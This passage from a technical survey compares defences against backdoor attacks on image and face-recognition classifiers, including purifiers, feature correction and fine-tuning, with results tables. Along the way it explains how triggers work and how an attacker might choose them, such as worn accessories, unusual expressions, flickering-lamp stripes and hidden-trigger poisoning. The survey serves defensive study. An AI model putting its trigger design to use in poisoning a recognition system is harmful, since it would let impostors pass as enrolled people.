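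With 8×8 blocks, clean accuracy falls to between 71% and 77%. The attack success rate (ASR) doesn't always fall, and for BadNets it rises from 7.2% to 13.4%. Converting the image to greyscale instead of blurring it leaves Blended's ASR at 99.4%, presumably because the pattern keeps its shape.

Unlike BDMAE, ZIP works against a trigger pattern spread over the image. In Shi and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, ZIP reduced the ASR of the Blended attack to 7.8%, while BDMAE left it at 99.9%. BDMAE was better against the BadNets patch, with an ASR of 1.1% and a smaller loss of CA than ZIP.

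Later tests cast doubt on ZIP's results for patches. *BadToken* (2025) used ZIP to defend LLaVA, a model that describes images in words, and found that purification weakened the attack but often left recognisable trigger patterns, especially patches. These leftover patterns fit the A†Ap term. *Lite-BD* (2026) retested ZIP on CIFAR-10 and measured an ASR of 100% for BadNets, compared with the 5.5% originally reported.

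Shi and colleagues mention faces when they argue that a diffusion model will recognise and preserve an image's real content, but none of the three datasets tests face recognition. ZIP lowered accuracy by at most 4.7 points on Imagenette, so large images alone don't cause a heavy loss. However, Imagenette's classes include churches and parachutes, which a model can tell apart without much detail.

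A face classifier can also tolerate some blur. When Sun and colleagues applied their stronger blur, which smooths over a 3×3 window, to VGGFace2, CA fell only from 95.5% to 95.2%. But the icon triggers still worked, with an ASR of 89.4%. ZIP would probably need much wider blocks to damage a 15×15 icon. With 8×8 blocks, a 224×224 face becomes a grid of 28×28 averages, and the diffusion model has to supply 63 of every 64 independent values. ZIP's tests don't show whether the result would still look like the same person.

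### SampDetox and BDFirewall

DiffPure uses one noise level for the whole image, so a defender has to choose between leaving a patch in place and damaging everything around it. According to *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, SampDetox first adds a little noise everywhere to disrupt faint triggers. It then uses structural similarity to locate visible triggers, adds much stronger noise there, and restores the image with a diffusion model. Like ZIP, SampDetox treats the classifier as a black box.

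In terms of the earlier table, SampDetox can use something like t* = 0.1 on most of a face and t* = 0.6 or more on an icon. That should preserve identity better than heavy noise everywhere, if SampDetox finds the icon. It looks for the icon using structural similarity, as does BDMAE's image score, which was unreliable on faces when used alone. If SampDetox mistakes an eye for the icon, the diffusion model will replace the eye with a generated one.

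*BDFirewall* divides triggers more finely, by visibility, and attributes ZIP's failures to using the same global transformation for every trigger. It deals with high-visibility triggers first, then semi-visible ones, then low-visibility ones. This order makes sense because the later steps can be gentler once a conspicuous patch is gone. But some parts of a trigger can't be detected. The paper's example is a trigger with black parts on a black background, where those parts look just like the clean area around them.

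Both methods reduce unnecessary changes to the image, but neither design includes a check that a regenerated face still belongs to the same person.

### A plausible frog and a plausible stranger

The changes a diffusion purifier makes to an image matter more in face recognition than in CIFAR-10 classification, because a person's name covers a much narrower range of images than a label such as "frog". A frog with altered markings is still a frog, and a CIFAR-10 classifier gives the right answer. But the same kind of change to a face, such as a different nose shape and a different distance between the eyes, may produce a convincing photograph of a person who doesn't exist.

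Given a noisy image, a diffusion model generates a plausible image that matches the features still visible. At low noise, nearly every plausible image shows the original person. As noise hides the finer features, more people match those that remain, so even a perfect model would sometimes generate the wrong person. A better model can avoid deformed faces, but it can't recover information the noise has destroyed.

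Regenerating the digits on a traffic sign may produce a believable but incorrect speed limit, which is a serious error for the same reason as with faces. Faces are the extreme case because a recognition system may have to distinguish thousands of people with the same general arrangement of features.

The consequences depend on how the system uses the face. For a phone, a regenerated stranger is mainly a nuisance, because the system almost always rejects the owner and they have to try again. In a search of a watchlist, the system compares the stranger with everyone on the list. With 10,000 people and a FAR of 0.01%, the chance of at least one false match is

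1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

This assumes that the comparisons are independent and that the generated face behaves like a random real one. Any innocent passer-by faces the same risk in such a search, but here the purifier has also hidden the person who was in front of the camera.

An operator or a quality check can usually detect a blurred face and reject it. A diffusion model produces a sharp image, so both may miss that the features have changed.

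### Would a face-trained purifier do better?

A diffusion model trained on faces should repair them more convincingly than one trained on ImageNet, because it would have learned that eyes usually match and that an icon doesn't belong on a cheek. Nie and colleagues provide some encouraging evidence on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, presumably using a diffusion model trained on faces. Under a strong attack that takes the purifier into account, accuracy on the attacked images was 15.6 percentage points higher with DiffPure than with earlier purifiers. In their examples at t* = 0.3, the purified faces look much like the clean ones.

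But those classifiers predicted attributes rather than identifying people. If the attribute is smiling, a purifier can replace the face with that of a different smiling person, and the prediction will still count as correct. The models also had no backdoor, and the attacks were faint adversarial perturbations, which noise can hide early, as the table above shows. Hiding a visible icon takes more noise, which makes the purifier more likely to change the person's identity.

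Failed impersonations alone don't show that a purifier preserves identity, since an impersonation also fails when the purifier generates somebody else's face. A fairer test would also purify clean photographs and compare each person's embedding before and after, using a face model that the attacker hasn't tampered with.

One could try to build this comparison into the purifier, by steering each denoising step towards an image with the same face embedding as the input. The difficulty is choosing the embedding:

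- If it comes from the suspect extractor, a triggered photograph already has the attacker's chosen embedding. Preserving it means preserving the effect of the backdoor.
- If it comes from the enrolled photograph, the purifier makes whoever is at the camera look more like the person they claim to be, which helps an impostor.
- If it comes from a separate, trusted extractor, the guidance could work. But a defender who has a trusted extractor of similar quality could simply use it for recognition and discard the suspect one.

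The third option might still make sense if the trusted model is smaller and less accurate, so that it can detect a change of identity but isn't good enough to run the system. It would also have to work on images that contain the trigger. A trusted model has no backdoor for an icon to activate, but a large enough pattern over the face could still distort its embedding.

Purifying only the images that a detector flags may be an easier way to keep faces recognisable, although the detector would miss some triggers. Shi and colleagues suggest this approach to save time when images arrive one by one. If the detector wrongly flagged 4% of clean faces and the purifier made half of all clean faces unrecognisable (both figures are invented), purification would lock out only 2% of legitimate users.

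## Patch, blended and warping triggers compared

BDMAE removes small patches that ZIP often leaves in place, while ZIP weakens whole-image patterns that BDMAE hardly affects. Both results make sense given how each kind of trigger reaches the network. The same reasoning predicts the performance of other purifiers well for blended patterns, only partly for patches, and incorrectly for warps.

### What a purifier has to destroy

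A network recognises a patch by its appearance and, if the patch never moved during training, by its position. Shrinking the image should smear a 3×3 patch but leave a larger one recognisable. Repainting should remove a patch of either size if the purifier finds it. Regeneration should work least well on a large, high-contrast patch, which survives the noise or blur best.

A blended pattern is faint at every pixel, so a network has to combine evidence from the whole image. Suppose it multiplies each pixel by the matching pixel of the pattern and adds up the results. Real networks are more complicated, but this sum shows why a faint pattern works. If the pattern is random noise with a mean of zero and the same spread of brightness as the photograph, then

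pattern's contribution ÷ typical contribution of the photograph = α√n / (1 − α)

where α is the blend ratio and n is the number of pixels. With α = 0.2, the ratio is 8 for a 32×32 image and 28 for a 112×112 face. BDMAE repaints at most a quarter of the image, which would lower these figures to 6 and 21, so the pattern would still be easy to detect.

Moving the pattern can weaken the trigger more, but how much depends on the pattern's appearance. Neighbouring pixels in random noise are unrelated, so a shift of one pixel brings the pattern's contribution close to zero. A cartoon made of shapes ten pixels wide still matches its unshifted version by about 80% after a shift of two pixels. Resizing should therefore work better on noise than on a cartoon. Regeneration should too, because a diffusion model is unlikely to recreate random texture but may reproduce a smooth pattern as shading.

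A warp reads each pixel from a slightly displaced position:

x′(p) = x(p + δ(p))

Here p is a position in the image and δ is the displacement field. On a 32×32 image, ShrinkPad-4 reduces a half-pixel displacement to 0.44 pixels. It also shifts the whole field by a few pixels, but WaNet's control points are about ten pixels apart, so the field changes little over that shift. Resizing should therefore barely weaken a warp. Repainting a quarter of the image would leave the other three quarters warped. Regenerating the image from a blurred version should work best, because a half-pixel displacement hardly changes the blurred image and so gives the diffusion model little information from which to recreate the warp.

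### ShrinkPad and ZIP on seven attacks

Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, tested both purifiers on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. They trained the backdoored models with BackdoorBench, a software benchmark by Wu, Chen and colleagues. They used BadNets, Blended, WaNet and the input-aware attack, as well as Blind, which tampers with the training code; Bpp, which reduces the number of colours; and FTrojan, which hides its trigger in the image's frequencies.

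The table shows BA in per cent for a PreActResNet18 network. Without a defence, BA was at most 7.1% for every attack except Blind on GTSRB, which did not train properly.

| Attack | ShrinkPad, CIFAR-10 | ShrinkPad, GTSRB | ZIP, CIFAR-10 | ZIP, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 67.4 | 27.1 | 27.2 | 6.3 |
| Blended | 33.8 | 4.1 | 45.0 | 31.3 |
| WaNet | 65.6 | 41.7 | 33.6 | 31.3 |
| Blind | 26.9 | 33.7 | 0.6 | 27.7 |
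| Bpp | 75.9 | 28.2 | 63.2 | 69.9 |
| FTrojan | 78.9 | 91.7 | 61.0 | 67.6 |
| InputAware | 62.4 | 58.5 | 40.2 | 50.4 |

On the same graphics card, ShrinkPad took about 3 milliseconds per image and ZIP took about 1.4 to 1.5 seconds, nearly 500 times as long. ZIP still did worse than ShrinkPad on six of the seven CIFAR-10 attacks, all except Blended.

The benchmark includes no faces. It also does not report clean accuracy or ASR after purification, so a low BA alone does not show whether the trigger or the purifier caused the errors. The FTrojan results help separate the two. On GTSRB, the FTrojan model had a CA of 98.1% without a defence and a BA of 91.7% after ShrinkPad, so image damage can account for at most about six points. If ShrinkPad damages images similarly for the other models, nearly all of the loss for Blended comes from the trigger. On CIFAR-10, under the same assumption, image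 damage accounts for at most 15 of the 60 points lost on Blended.

ShrinkPad did worse on Blended than on BadNets or WaNet on both image sets, as expected if the blended pattern has broad shapes. ZIP did better on Blended than on BadNets, which also fits. But ZIP did no better on WaNet than on Blended, although WaNet's warp should have been the easiest of the three triggers for it. All seven of ZIP's GTSRB figures are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that it was tested on only 256 images, with a margin of error of about six points, so small differences in that column mean little.

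ShrinkPad's low score for BadNets on traffic signs is harder to explain. Training may have included random cropping after the patch was added, which would make the attack resemble the hardened version that Li and colleagues built.

FIRE, proposed by Ahlers and colleagues, corrects the network's internal features rather than the image. It requires access to those features, 100 clean images, and a stream of inputs that a detector has flagged as triggered. At each of several layers, it subtracts the average features of clean images from those of flagged images to get a direction associated with the trigger. It averages this with a second direction, the difference in features between the flagged images and copies with blur and altered colours. FIRE then subtracts the combined direction from the current image's features and passes the result to the remaining layers. It tries the layers in order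 and keeps the first correction that changes the label. On CIFAR-10, BA for the first flagged image was 22.6% for BadNets, 25.4% for Blended and 17.6% for WaNet, but by the tenth it had risen to 86.2%, 64.0% and 71.4%. In a separate test with known triggers, correcting the earliest features was enough for BadNets and Blended, but gave a BA of only 13.3% for WaNet. Correcting the features two stages later raised this to 89.7%, so the network apparently needs several layers to turn a warp into a consistent signal.

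### Patches under ShrinkPad

Sun and colleagues tested ShrinkPad on images of objects and faces, shrinking both by the same proportions. Their weak setting removes an eighth of the width and height, and their strong setting removes a quarter. The table shows percentages averaged over several patches.

| Image set | CA, no defence | CA, weak | CA, strong | ASR, weak | ASR, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
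| CIFAR-10 | 93.3 | 90.7 | 86.7 | 45.0 | 57.9 |
| VGGFace2 | 95.5 | 93.8 | 88.3 | 62.5 | 38.3 |
| ImageNet50 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 51.1 | 29.8 |

The face classifier lost 1.7 points of clean accuracy at the weak setting and 7.2 at the strong one, compared with 2.6 and 6.6 for CIFAR-10. So in this test, the same relative shrinking did not reduce accuracy noticeably more for faces. This is weak evidence about aligned faces, because Sun and colleagues describe no alignment step. The loss also depends on the network, since the face results in the table are for a ResNet-50, but a VGG-16 lost 18.9 points at the strong setting.

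On faces, the weak setting can move a 15×15 icon by up to 28 pixels, almost twice its width, but ASR still averaged 62.5%, so moving the icon evidently isn't enough to stop the attack. The icon is still about 13 pixels wide at this setting, which leaves most of its shape intact. At the strong setting it is about 11 pixels wide, and ASR falls to 38.3%. ASR also varied by icon, from 28.9% to 90.6% at the weak setting.

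On CIFAR-10, the weak setting cut ASR to 3.1% for a 3×3 white patch but left it at 70.1% for a 3×3 coloured one, and stronger shrinking raised the coloured patch's ASR to 88.3%. The patches' position and size don't explain this difference. The low ASRs that Li and colleagues reported for ShrinkPad on CIFAR-10 therefore seem to depend on the particular patch, as well as on how the attacker trained the model.

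### Lite-BD: shrink, enlarge, then filter

*Lite-BD* first compares ten image transformations, each followed by an attempt to reverse it where possible. One shrinks the image to half size and enlarges it again, another blurs and sharpens it, and a third adds noise and removes it. The others include JPEG compression, rotation by 15 degrees and back, elastic deformation, and a median filter. The test used 100 CIFAR-10 images and five attacks, which were a blended pattern, BadNets, WaNet, Bpp, and SIG, which adds faint stripes across the image. Shrinking and enlarging lowered ASR most on average, followed by blurring and sharpening.

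The defence built on this result works in two stages:

1. Shrink the image by a random factor and enlarge it with a super-resolution network, which has learned to add realistic detail to small images. If the model's label changes, return that label.
2. If it does not change, split the enlarged image into bands of fine to coarse detail with a Fourier transform. Remove one band at a time and query the model. If any removal changes the label, use the version without the finest such band, after sharpening its edges. Otherwise, return the original image.

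The version with the Real-ESRGAN super-resolution network did best on CIFAR-10. Each cell in the table below gives CA / ASR / BA in per cent, and the table includes ZIP's results from the same tests.

| Images and attack | Lite-BD | ZIP |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 86.5 / 2.4 / 91.1 | 88.6 / 100 / 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Blend | 88.5 / 2.3 / 83.8 | 88.1 / 6.4 / 72.4 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 88.6 / 5.2 / 87.7 | 87.9 / 5.4 / 82.7 |
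| GTSRB, BadNets | 91.2 / 54.4 / 43.6 | 94.2 / 50.6 / 60.4 |
| GTSRB, Blend | 95.8 / 17.7 / 65.7 | 94.7 / 77.4 / 36.0 |
| GTSRB, WaNet | 61.3 / 21.8 / 71.6 | 94.7 / 14.1 / 92.8 |

Lite-BD is also faster, taking about 0.05 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 1.7 for ZIP and 6.2 for SampDetox. But its advantage on CIFAR-10 only partly holds on traffic signs, where it left more than half of the patch attacks working.

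ShrinkPad changes both the appearance and the position of a patch. The first stage changes the patch's appearance but returns it to its original place, and this alone cut the ASR of BadNets on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 4.0%. Damaging a patch's shape can therefore disable it even if its position stays the same.

The first stage also cut WaNet's ASR to 6.6%, although enlarging the image restores the warp's displacement to its original size. The network must therefore have relied on more than the displacement. It probably relied on fine detail along edges, where moving the image by half a pixel changes the brightness most. Nguyen and Tran tried to stop networks from learning such pixel-level clues, but some may have remained. ShrinkPad also blurs edges, which may explain why it did better on the warp than its small effect on the geometry would suggest.

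Two smooth or repeating patterns survived the first stage, as expected from the reasoning about blended triggers. ASR stayed at 95.3% for SIG's stripes and 94.4% for LF, a pattern that changes gradually across the image. Removing frequency bands works better here because each pattern occupies a narrow range of frequencies. With the second stage alone, ASR was 3.2% for SIG and 21.1% for LF. Running both stages raised SIG's ASR to 22.6%.

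Lite-BD's rule for choosing an output makes errors on clean images more likely. If the model already classifies a clean image correctly, any change of label is a mistake, but Lite-BD accepts a change in the first stage and, if there is none, searches for one band by band. This would explain why BA is higher than CA for BadNets on CIFAR-10, because a triggered image usually gets its true label in the first stage and stops there, while a clean image goes on to the filters. The rule may also account for much of the 34-point fall in CA on traffic signs with the WaNet model.

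For face verification, the equivalent rule would look for a change from acceptance to rejection. A legitimate user would have to pass the super-resolution stage and every filter, so a single rejection could lock them out. Super-resolution could also add false facial detail, as diffusion models do. Lite-BD's tests include no faces, so the size of either problem is unknown.

### Why the ZIP results disagree

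ZIP's BA on CIFAR-10 with WaNet is 82.7% in the tests for *Lite-BD* but 33.6% in those by Ahlers and colleagues. For blended patterns, the figures are 72.4% and 45.0%, and the original tests by Shi and colleagues gave 58.0%. One possible reason for the higher *Lite-BD* figures is that the diffusion model in that comparison was trained on the image sets used in the test, which should help it restore small images.

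That doesn't explain the results on patches, where ZIP's BA ranges from 2.2% in *Lite-BD* to 79.1% in the original tests. The patch in *Lite-BD* is 6×6 pixels, four times the area of a 3×3 patch, and *Lite-BD* suggests that the diffusion models rebuild it. SampDetox also failed on this patch, with an ASR of 98.8%, even though it is supposed to apply extra noise to visible triggers. ZIP did worse on BadNets than on Blended or WaNet in both of the later CIFAR-10 comparisons, and this pattern is more informative than any single percentage.

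The ShrinkPad figures in *Lite-BD* are less credible. *Lite-BD* reports an average CA of 69.6% on CIFAR-10 and only 8.2% on traffic signs, while Sun and colleagues measured 86.7% and 92.8% with their strong setting. The two studies used different networks for the signs, but both used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. An extreme setting or a mistake in the code seems more likely than a real difference of that size, so *Lite-BD* provides little evidence that its method beats a well-tuned ShrinkPad.

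### Blended triggers on faces

Sun and colleagues' Blended attack on VGGFace2 used the 15×15 block of faint noise mentioned earlier as its trigger, so it does not test a pattern spread over a face. Without a defence, CA was 95.1% and ASR 98.1%. Februus cut ASR to 21.4% with a BA of 74.6% using one heat map, and to 23.6% with a BA of 72.5% using the other. It did better on the coloured icons, where BA was about 89%.

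Sun and colleagues describe blurring and ShrinkPad as suitable against this attack. In their results on ImageNet10, whose photographs are the same size as the faces, weak ShrinkPad left an ASR of 4.8% and a BA of 83.3%, while the better version of BDMAE left 14.3% and 73.1%. The result is usually the reverse for icons, which BDMAE removes and ShrinkPad often doesn't. Shrinking an image even slightly destroys a pattern of random pixels but preserves an icon's outline.

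Chen and colleagues introduced the blended attack in 2017 to target face recognition, and its trigger could cover the whole photograph. None of the purifier studies discussed so far used that attack on faces. In the closest test, Qiu and colleagues put a watermark across faces from PubFig, and ShrinkPad-4 hardly weakened this watermark attack.

A whole-face pattern could be even harder to remove than the CIFAR-10 results suggest. In the simple sum above, the pattern stands out more as the number of pixels grows, and the same is true against the noise that a diffusion purifier adds. At the noise level t* = 0.3, the faint pattern in the earlier example was a tenth as strong as the noise at each pixel. Summed over a 224×224 image, it would be about 22 times as strong as the combined noise. A network that has learned the pattern could still detect it in the noised image, so the defense would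 depend on the diffusion model removing the pattern when it restores the image.

### Warps on faces

Nguyen and Tran used WaNet, a warping trigger, to attack a classifier of facial attributes on CelebA, but the defences they tried were not purifiers. Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch that sends any image to a given label, and Fine-Pruning removes neurons from the model. Neither stopped WaNet on any of their image sets. They also tried STRIP, a detector that overlays other images on the input and checks whether the label stays the same, as it tends to when a strong trigger is present. The overlay broke WaNet's warp, so the backdoored model behaved like a clean one and STRIP did not detect the attack. This is mildly encouraging for purification because it shows that changing the image can disable the trigger. But an overlay also disrupts the face, so the result does not show that a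 purifier could disable the warp while keeping the person recognisable.

Face alignment is unlikely to remove a warp by itself. The aligner can shift, rotate and uniformly scale a face, which takes four parameters, while WaNet's 4×4 grid of control points has 32. Alignment can cancel any part of the warp that resembles those three changes, but the rest reaches the recogniser. Cropping and resizing the face could still blur the fine edge detail that the CIFAR-10 network seems to have used.

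*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (2025) covers blended triggers, WaNet and triggers worn on faces, but the defense works on the model's internal activations, so its results aren't evidence about purifying images.

### Results by trigger and purifier

Figures are BA in per cent unless marked as ASR. A range covers different studies or settings. "No face test" means that none of the studies discussed above tried that combination, though other studies may have.

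| Trigger | Images | ShrinkPad | BDMAE | ZIP | Lite-BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | CIFAR-10 | 67 | 91 | 2 to 79 | 91 |
| Patch | Faces | 36 to 54 for icons; ASR 1.5 for a square on PubFig | 92 | No face test | No face test |
| Blended pattern | CIFAR-10 | 34 | ASR 99.9 | 45 to 72 | 84 |
| Blended pattern | Faces | ASR 99.5 for a watermark on PubFig | No face test of a whole-image pattern | No face test | No face test |
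| Warp | CIFAR-10 | 66 | No separate result | 34 to 83 | 88 |
| Warp | Faces | No face test | No face test | No face test | No face test |

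## Triggers made of glasses, makeup and expressions

Purifiers such as BDMAE can find an icon pasted on a cheek because it looks out of place in a photograph of a face. Sunglasses, lipstick and raised eyebrows are normal in such photographs. When one of them is the trigger, a purifier has to erase a plausible part of the picture, which may cover or overlap the features that identify the person.

### Sunglasses, tattoos and masks

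*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* tests sunglasses, a tattoo and face masks as triggers. The photographs come from ROF, a collection of 5,559 images of 180 celebrities. Every celebrity wears sunglasses in some of the pictures, and those pictures supplied the sunglasses trigger. Snapchat filters added a single tattoo design or one of several face masks to create the other triggers. Each trigger had its own ResNet-50 classifier for ten people. Without a defence, ASR was 86.2% for sunglasses, 72.1% for the tattoo and 99.7% for masks.

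Real sunglasses vary in shape, and their size and angle differ between photographs, so the network must have learned to respond to sunglasses in general rather than to a fixed set of pixels. ShrinkPad would probably do badly against such a backdoor, since it failed on CIFAR-10 when the attacker varied the trigger's size and position during training. The study compared only defences that change the model, not ShrinkPad or any other purifier.

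If the trigger is a common object, honest users will sometimes wear it too. If 5% of ordinary photographs included sunglasses and the backdoor worked on 86% of them, the system would identify about 4% of all photographs as the same wrong person, and an operator would probably notice. A rarer object would be safer for the attacker in this respect, but it would also be easier for a restorer to detect as unusual.

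### Makeup and expressions

In MakeupAttack (2024), the trigger is makeup such as lipstick, eyeliner or blush. The original attack uses makeup transfer, which copies makeup from one face and fits it to another. *From Detection to Correction* tests a defence against a simpler version, a patch trigger whose mask follows regions such as the lips or eyelids. The makeup moves with the face, so it passes through the aligner intact.

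An attacker could also use a facial expression as the trigger, which requires adding nothing to the face. Smiling or raising the eyebrows moves the skin, much like an image warp, but also exposes teeth or creates wrinkles. To disable the trigger, a purifier would have to return the face to a neutral expression. A smile would be a poor choice because honest users would often set off the backdoor. An unusual combination, such as one closed eye and a puffed cheek, would avoid this problem.

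### Stripes from a flickering light

*Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates that an attacker can also put a trigger on a face without touching it, using an LED lamp. Many phone cameras read their sensor one line at a time. If a lamp switches on and off quickly, the camera records some lines while it is on and others while it is off, so the photograph comes out striped. If the camera reads 75,000 lines a second, a lamp flickering 446 times a second produces a new stripe every 168 lines. People stop noticing flicker above about 70 times a second, so the room looks normally lit.

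The attacker installs the lamp where the victim enrols, then stands under a similar lamp to impersonate the victim. The poisoned photographs are labelled with the correct name, and the attacker needs no access to the training data. Li and colleagues used both white stripes and coloured ones, which they made by flickering red, green and blue lights at different rates. They searched for the best rates using LFW photographs and a public face model, SphereFace.

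Most tests used simulated stripes and counted an attack as successful if any of three attempts worked. In the first set of tests, the researchers added stripes to 20 training photographs of a victim and fine-tuned a VGGFace classifier. With coloured stripes, ASR was 88.6% for a classifier of 105 people from PubFig and 86.0% for one of 1,283 people from YouTube videos.

They also attacked three verification systems without retraining them. At a threshold set for a FAR of 0.1%, coloured stripes had an ASR of 81.7% on SphereFace, and two commercial systems were at least as vulnerable. This isn't a backdoor in the sense used so far, because these models contain no planted behaviour. The stripes make two faces look alike to the model, as the wave pattern did in the tests by Le Roux and colleagues, but a purifier would still have to remove the stripes.

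The attack was weaker with a real lamp. Among five volunteers, it succeeded in one to four of the ten pairings, depending on the phone, the face model and the stripes. In a test with one phone and SphereFace, it failed completely when the lamp was 1.5 metres from the camera.

The researchers then tried to purify the simulated images with a destriping algorithm. The table shows percentages before and after destriping, assuming the verification test used SphereFace, as the researchers' other detailed tests did. The last two columns show how often the system still recognised the victim.

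| Task and stripes | ASR before | ASR after | Victim before | Victim after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig classifier, white | 76.6 | 25.5 | 92.0 | 89.3 |
| PubFig classifier, coloured | 88.6 | 79.8 | 97.5 | 90.0 |
| Verification, white | 34.1 | 18.1 | 92.2 | 83.6 |
| Verification, coloured | 81.7 | 52.8 | 91.7 | 88.8 |

The defender had a large advantage in this test, because they knew the trigger was made of stripes and used a tool designed to remove them. Coloured stripes still triggered the backdoor in most cases, perhaps because the three colours overlap irregularly. Destriping also made the victim harder to recognise, which Li and colleagues attribute to the loss of facial texture. This is one of the few purification tests of a pattern spread over a whole face.

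### What a restorer learns from faces

Training a restorer on faces should help it remove icons, but many of its training photographs will include glasses and makeup, so it also learns to reproduce faces with sunglasses. A diffusion model may remove the noise around the frames and produce a cleaner pair of sunglasses.

BDMAE has a similar problem. Suppose a pair of sunglasses covers 30 of the 196 tokens in BDMAE's grid. A random mask hides three quarters of the tokens, so the chance that it hides all 30 is less than 0.02%, compared with 75% for an icon inside one token. If part of a lens stays visible, a masked autoencoder that has learned to reconstruct faces can restore the rest. BDMAE would then miss the sunglasses, as it misses patterns that cover the whole image.

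A small trigger worn on the face can be easier to remove. Februus did well against a facial tattoo, probably because the skin it had to repaint looks much like the surrounding skin.

A purifier can't recover eyes hidden behind dark lenses. It can paint in a pair of eyes, but they will match the person's only by luck, so BA then depends on how well the model recognises the rest of the face. To remove lipstick, the purifier must guess the natural outline of the lips. Neutralising an expression changes the mouth, the cheeks and the skin around the eyes, all of which a face model may use.

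General image generators have struggled with this task. *From Detection to Correction* tested whether vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, could recreate poisoned images without the trigger. None restored the original accurately. Some returned wrong facial features or lost the person's identity, and others refused to produce a face. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may draw better faces, but no model can recover from the image what dark glasses hide. At a door or a border gate, the operator can ask the person to take them off.

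### TrueBiometric: flag the image, then correct it

*From Detection to Correction* proposes TrueBiometric, a defence that purifies only the images it flags. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) point out in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* that purifying genuine faces too would cause more false rejections.

The defence prompts five vision-language models to look for signs of a trigger in each image, and flags the image if at least three report one. It then adds calculated noise to the flagged image. The paper claims 100% detection and correction with no loss of accuracy on clean images.

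The detection test used 100 images each from PubFig, LFW and CIFAR-10. The triggers were makeup and a patch from a hidden-trigger attack, which disguises its poisoned training images as ordinary pictures. Of the 200 faces, 27 were poisoned, and the vote flagged all of them. This sample is so small that a detector that misses one poisoned face in ten would still catch all 27 about 6% of the time.

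The vote also flagged 6 of the 173 clean faces, while GPT-4.1, one of the five models, made no mistakes on the faces by itself. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 43 of the 90 clean PubFig faces. In the vote's five PubFig errors, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro outvoted the two OpenAI models.

The prompt helped by listing lipstick, blush, eyeshadow, stickers and patches as things to look for, but it doesn't list expressions. It includes hats and glasses only if they look digitally inserted, so the models might pass real sunglasses as normal. If they flagged every pair, purification would alter the photographs of many innocent people.

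The correction step has a more serious problem. It repeats the following update 200 times:

x ← x − α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here y is the person's true label, f is a classifier trained only on clean images, L is its classification error and α is the step size. Each update changes the pixels slightly to increase f's confidence in y. A limit keeps each pixel close to its original value.

The method therefore requires the identity of the person in the photograph, which is what a face recognition system is meant to determine. In an access system, the available labels are the identity the person claims and the identity the suspect model predicts. If an attacker is impersonating someone, both labels may be the victim's name, and the correction would make the classifier more likely to identify the attacker as the victim.

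It also needs a classifier with no backdoor, which could replace the suspect model. Yet the paper assumes that the defender has no verified clean data for training one.

The 100% correction rate is unsurprising given these advantages. The update is a standard way to compute adversarial examples, with the correct label as the target. The limits also let pixels change by up to 139 of 255 brightness levels on PubFig and 169 on LFW. With limits that loose, the same procedure could probably make f give almost any label, so getting the correct one does not show that the trigger is gone. The paper proves that a suitable correction exists, because subtracting the trigger restores the clean image, but not that the updates will find it.

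Sending every face to five commercial services also creates delays and privacy risks, which the paper acknowledges.

### BA-BAM: noise in the training images

*Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* (Zelenkova, Swallow and colleagues, 2022) describes BA-BAM, a defence that applies noise before the face model learns the backdoor. A detector screens the training set, BA-BAM adds random noise to the images it flags, and the face model then trains on the result. Because BA-BAM changes training images and not test images, it isn't input purification in the strict sense, and someone who downloads a finished model can't use it.

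The attack is a hidden-trigger attack. The attacker takes a photograph of the victim and changes it slightly until a network's internal features match those of the attacker's face with a patch on it. The altered photograph z still looks like the victim and keeps the victim's name:

minimise ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖², with z close to the victim's photograph

In this formula, f gives the internal features and s̃ is the patched photograph of the attacker. After training, the model labels the attacker as the victim when the patch is present.

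Both the detector and the face models use transfer learning, starting from networks already trained on ImageNet. Zelenkova and colleagues trained one detector on CelebA faces and another on small ImageNet photographs, and both were more than 99% accurate on poisoned and clean images. The detector can therefore work on faces without having trained on them. But the poisoned images used for training and testing came from the same method, so the results don't show whether the detector would recognise images poisoned in another way.

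They report that BA-BAM lowers accuracy by at most 2.4% and leaves an ASR of at most 20%. The main tests used 12 people from LFW, with Colin Powell as the attacker and George W. Bush as the victim. They selected the poisoned images by hand in the tests used to set the noise level, so those results don't account for the detector's mistakes.

Much of an ASR of 20% may be ordinary error. In the 12-person test, a model trained on clean data labelled 21.1% of Powell's unpatched photographs as Bush, so BA-BAM may have removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect.

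The choice of network makes the result less useful. Zelenkova and colleagues chose AlexNet, an old design, because the attack worked on it every time. When they fully retrained newer networks on the same kind of data, without any defence, ASR was only 13.2% for Inception, 8.0% for VGG and 5.6% for ResNet. Testing on the most vulnerable network is a reasonable way to stress a defence, but it provides little evidence about the networks a face recognition system would use today.

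### Moving the model's activations

Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense (PGBD) fine-tunes the backdoored model on a small set of clean images, so it needs the model's weights. It doesn't alter any images. The method is based on the idea that a trigger pushes an image's internal features from its true class towards the attacker's target class.

PGBD first finds the average features of each class, called a prototype. The direction from class c to the target class t is

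V = Pₜ − P_c

where Pₜ and P_c are the two prototypes. If the defender doesn't know the target, Neural Cleanse can guess it. For a clean image x with features f(x), PGBD computes the squared distance to the correct prototype:

Lₚ = ‖f(x) − P_c‖²

The gradient of this distance points from P_c towards f(x). PGBD then measures how closely the gradient lines up with V and adds the result to the usual classification error Lₒ:

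L = Lₒ + λ · cos(∇Lₚ, V)

The cosine is 1 if the image has moved straight towards the target class and −1 if it has moved directly away. Minimising L therefore trains the network to avoid moving images towards the target. λ is 10 in the experiments.

PGBD does not need to identify the trigger's pixels, so it suits sunglasses that look different in every photograph. The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning and FT-SAM, a more elaborate form of fine-tuning. Cells give CA / ASR in per cent.

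| Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning | FT-SAM | PGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
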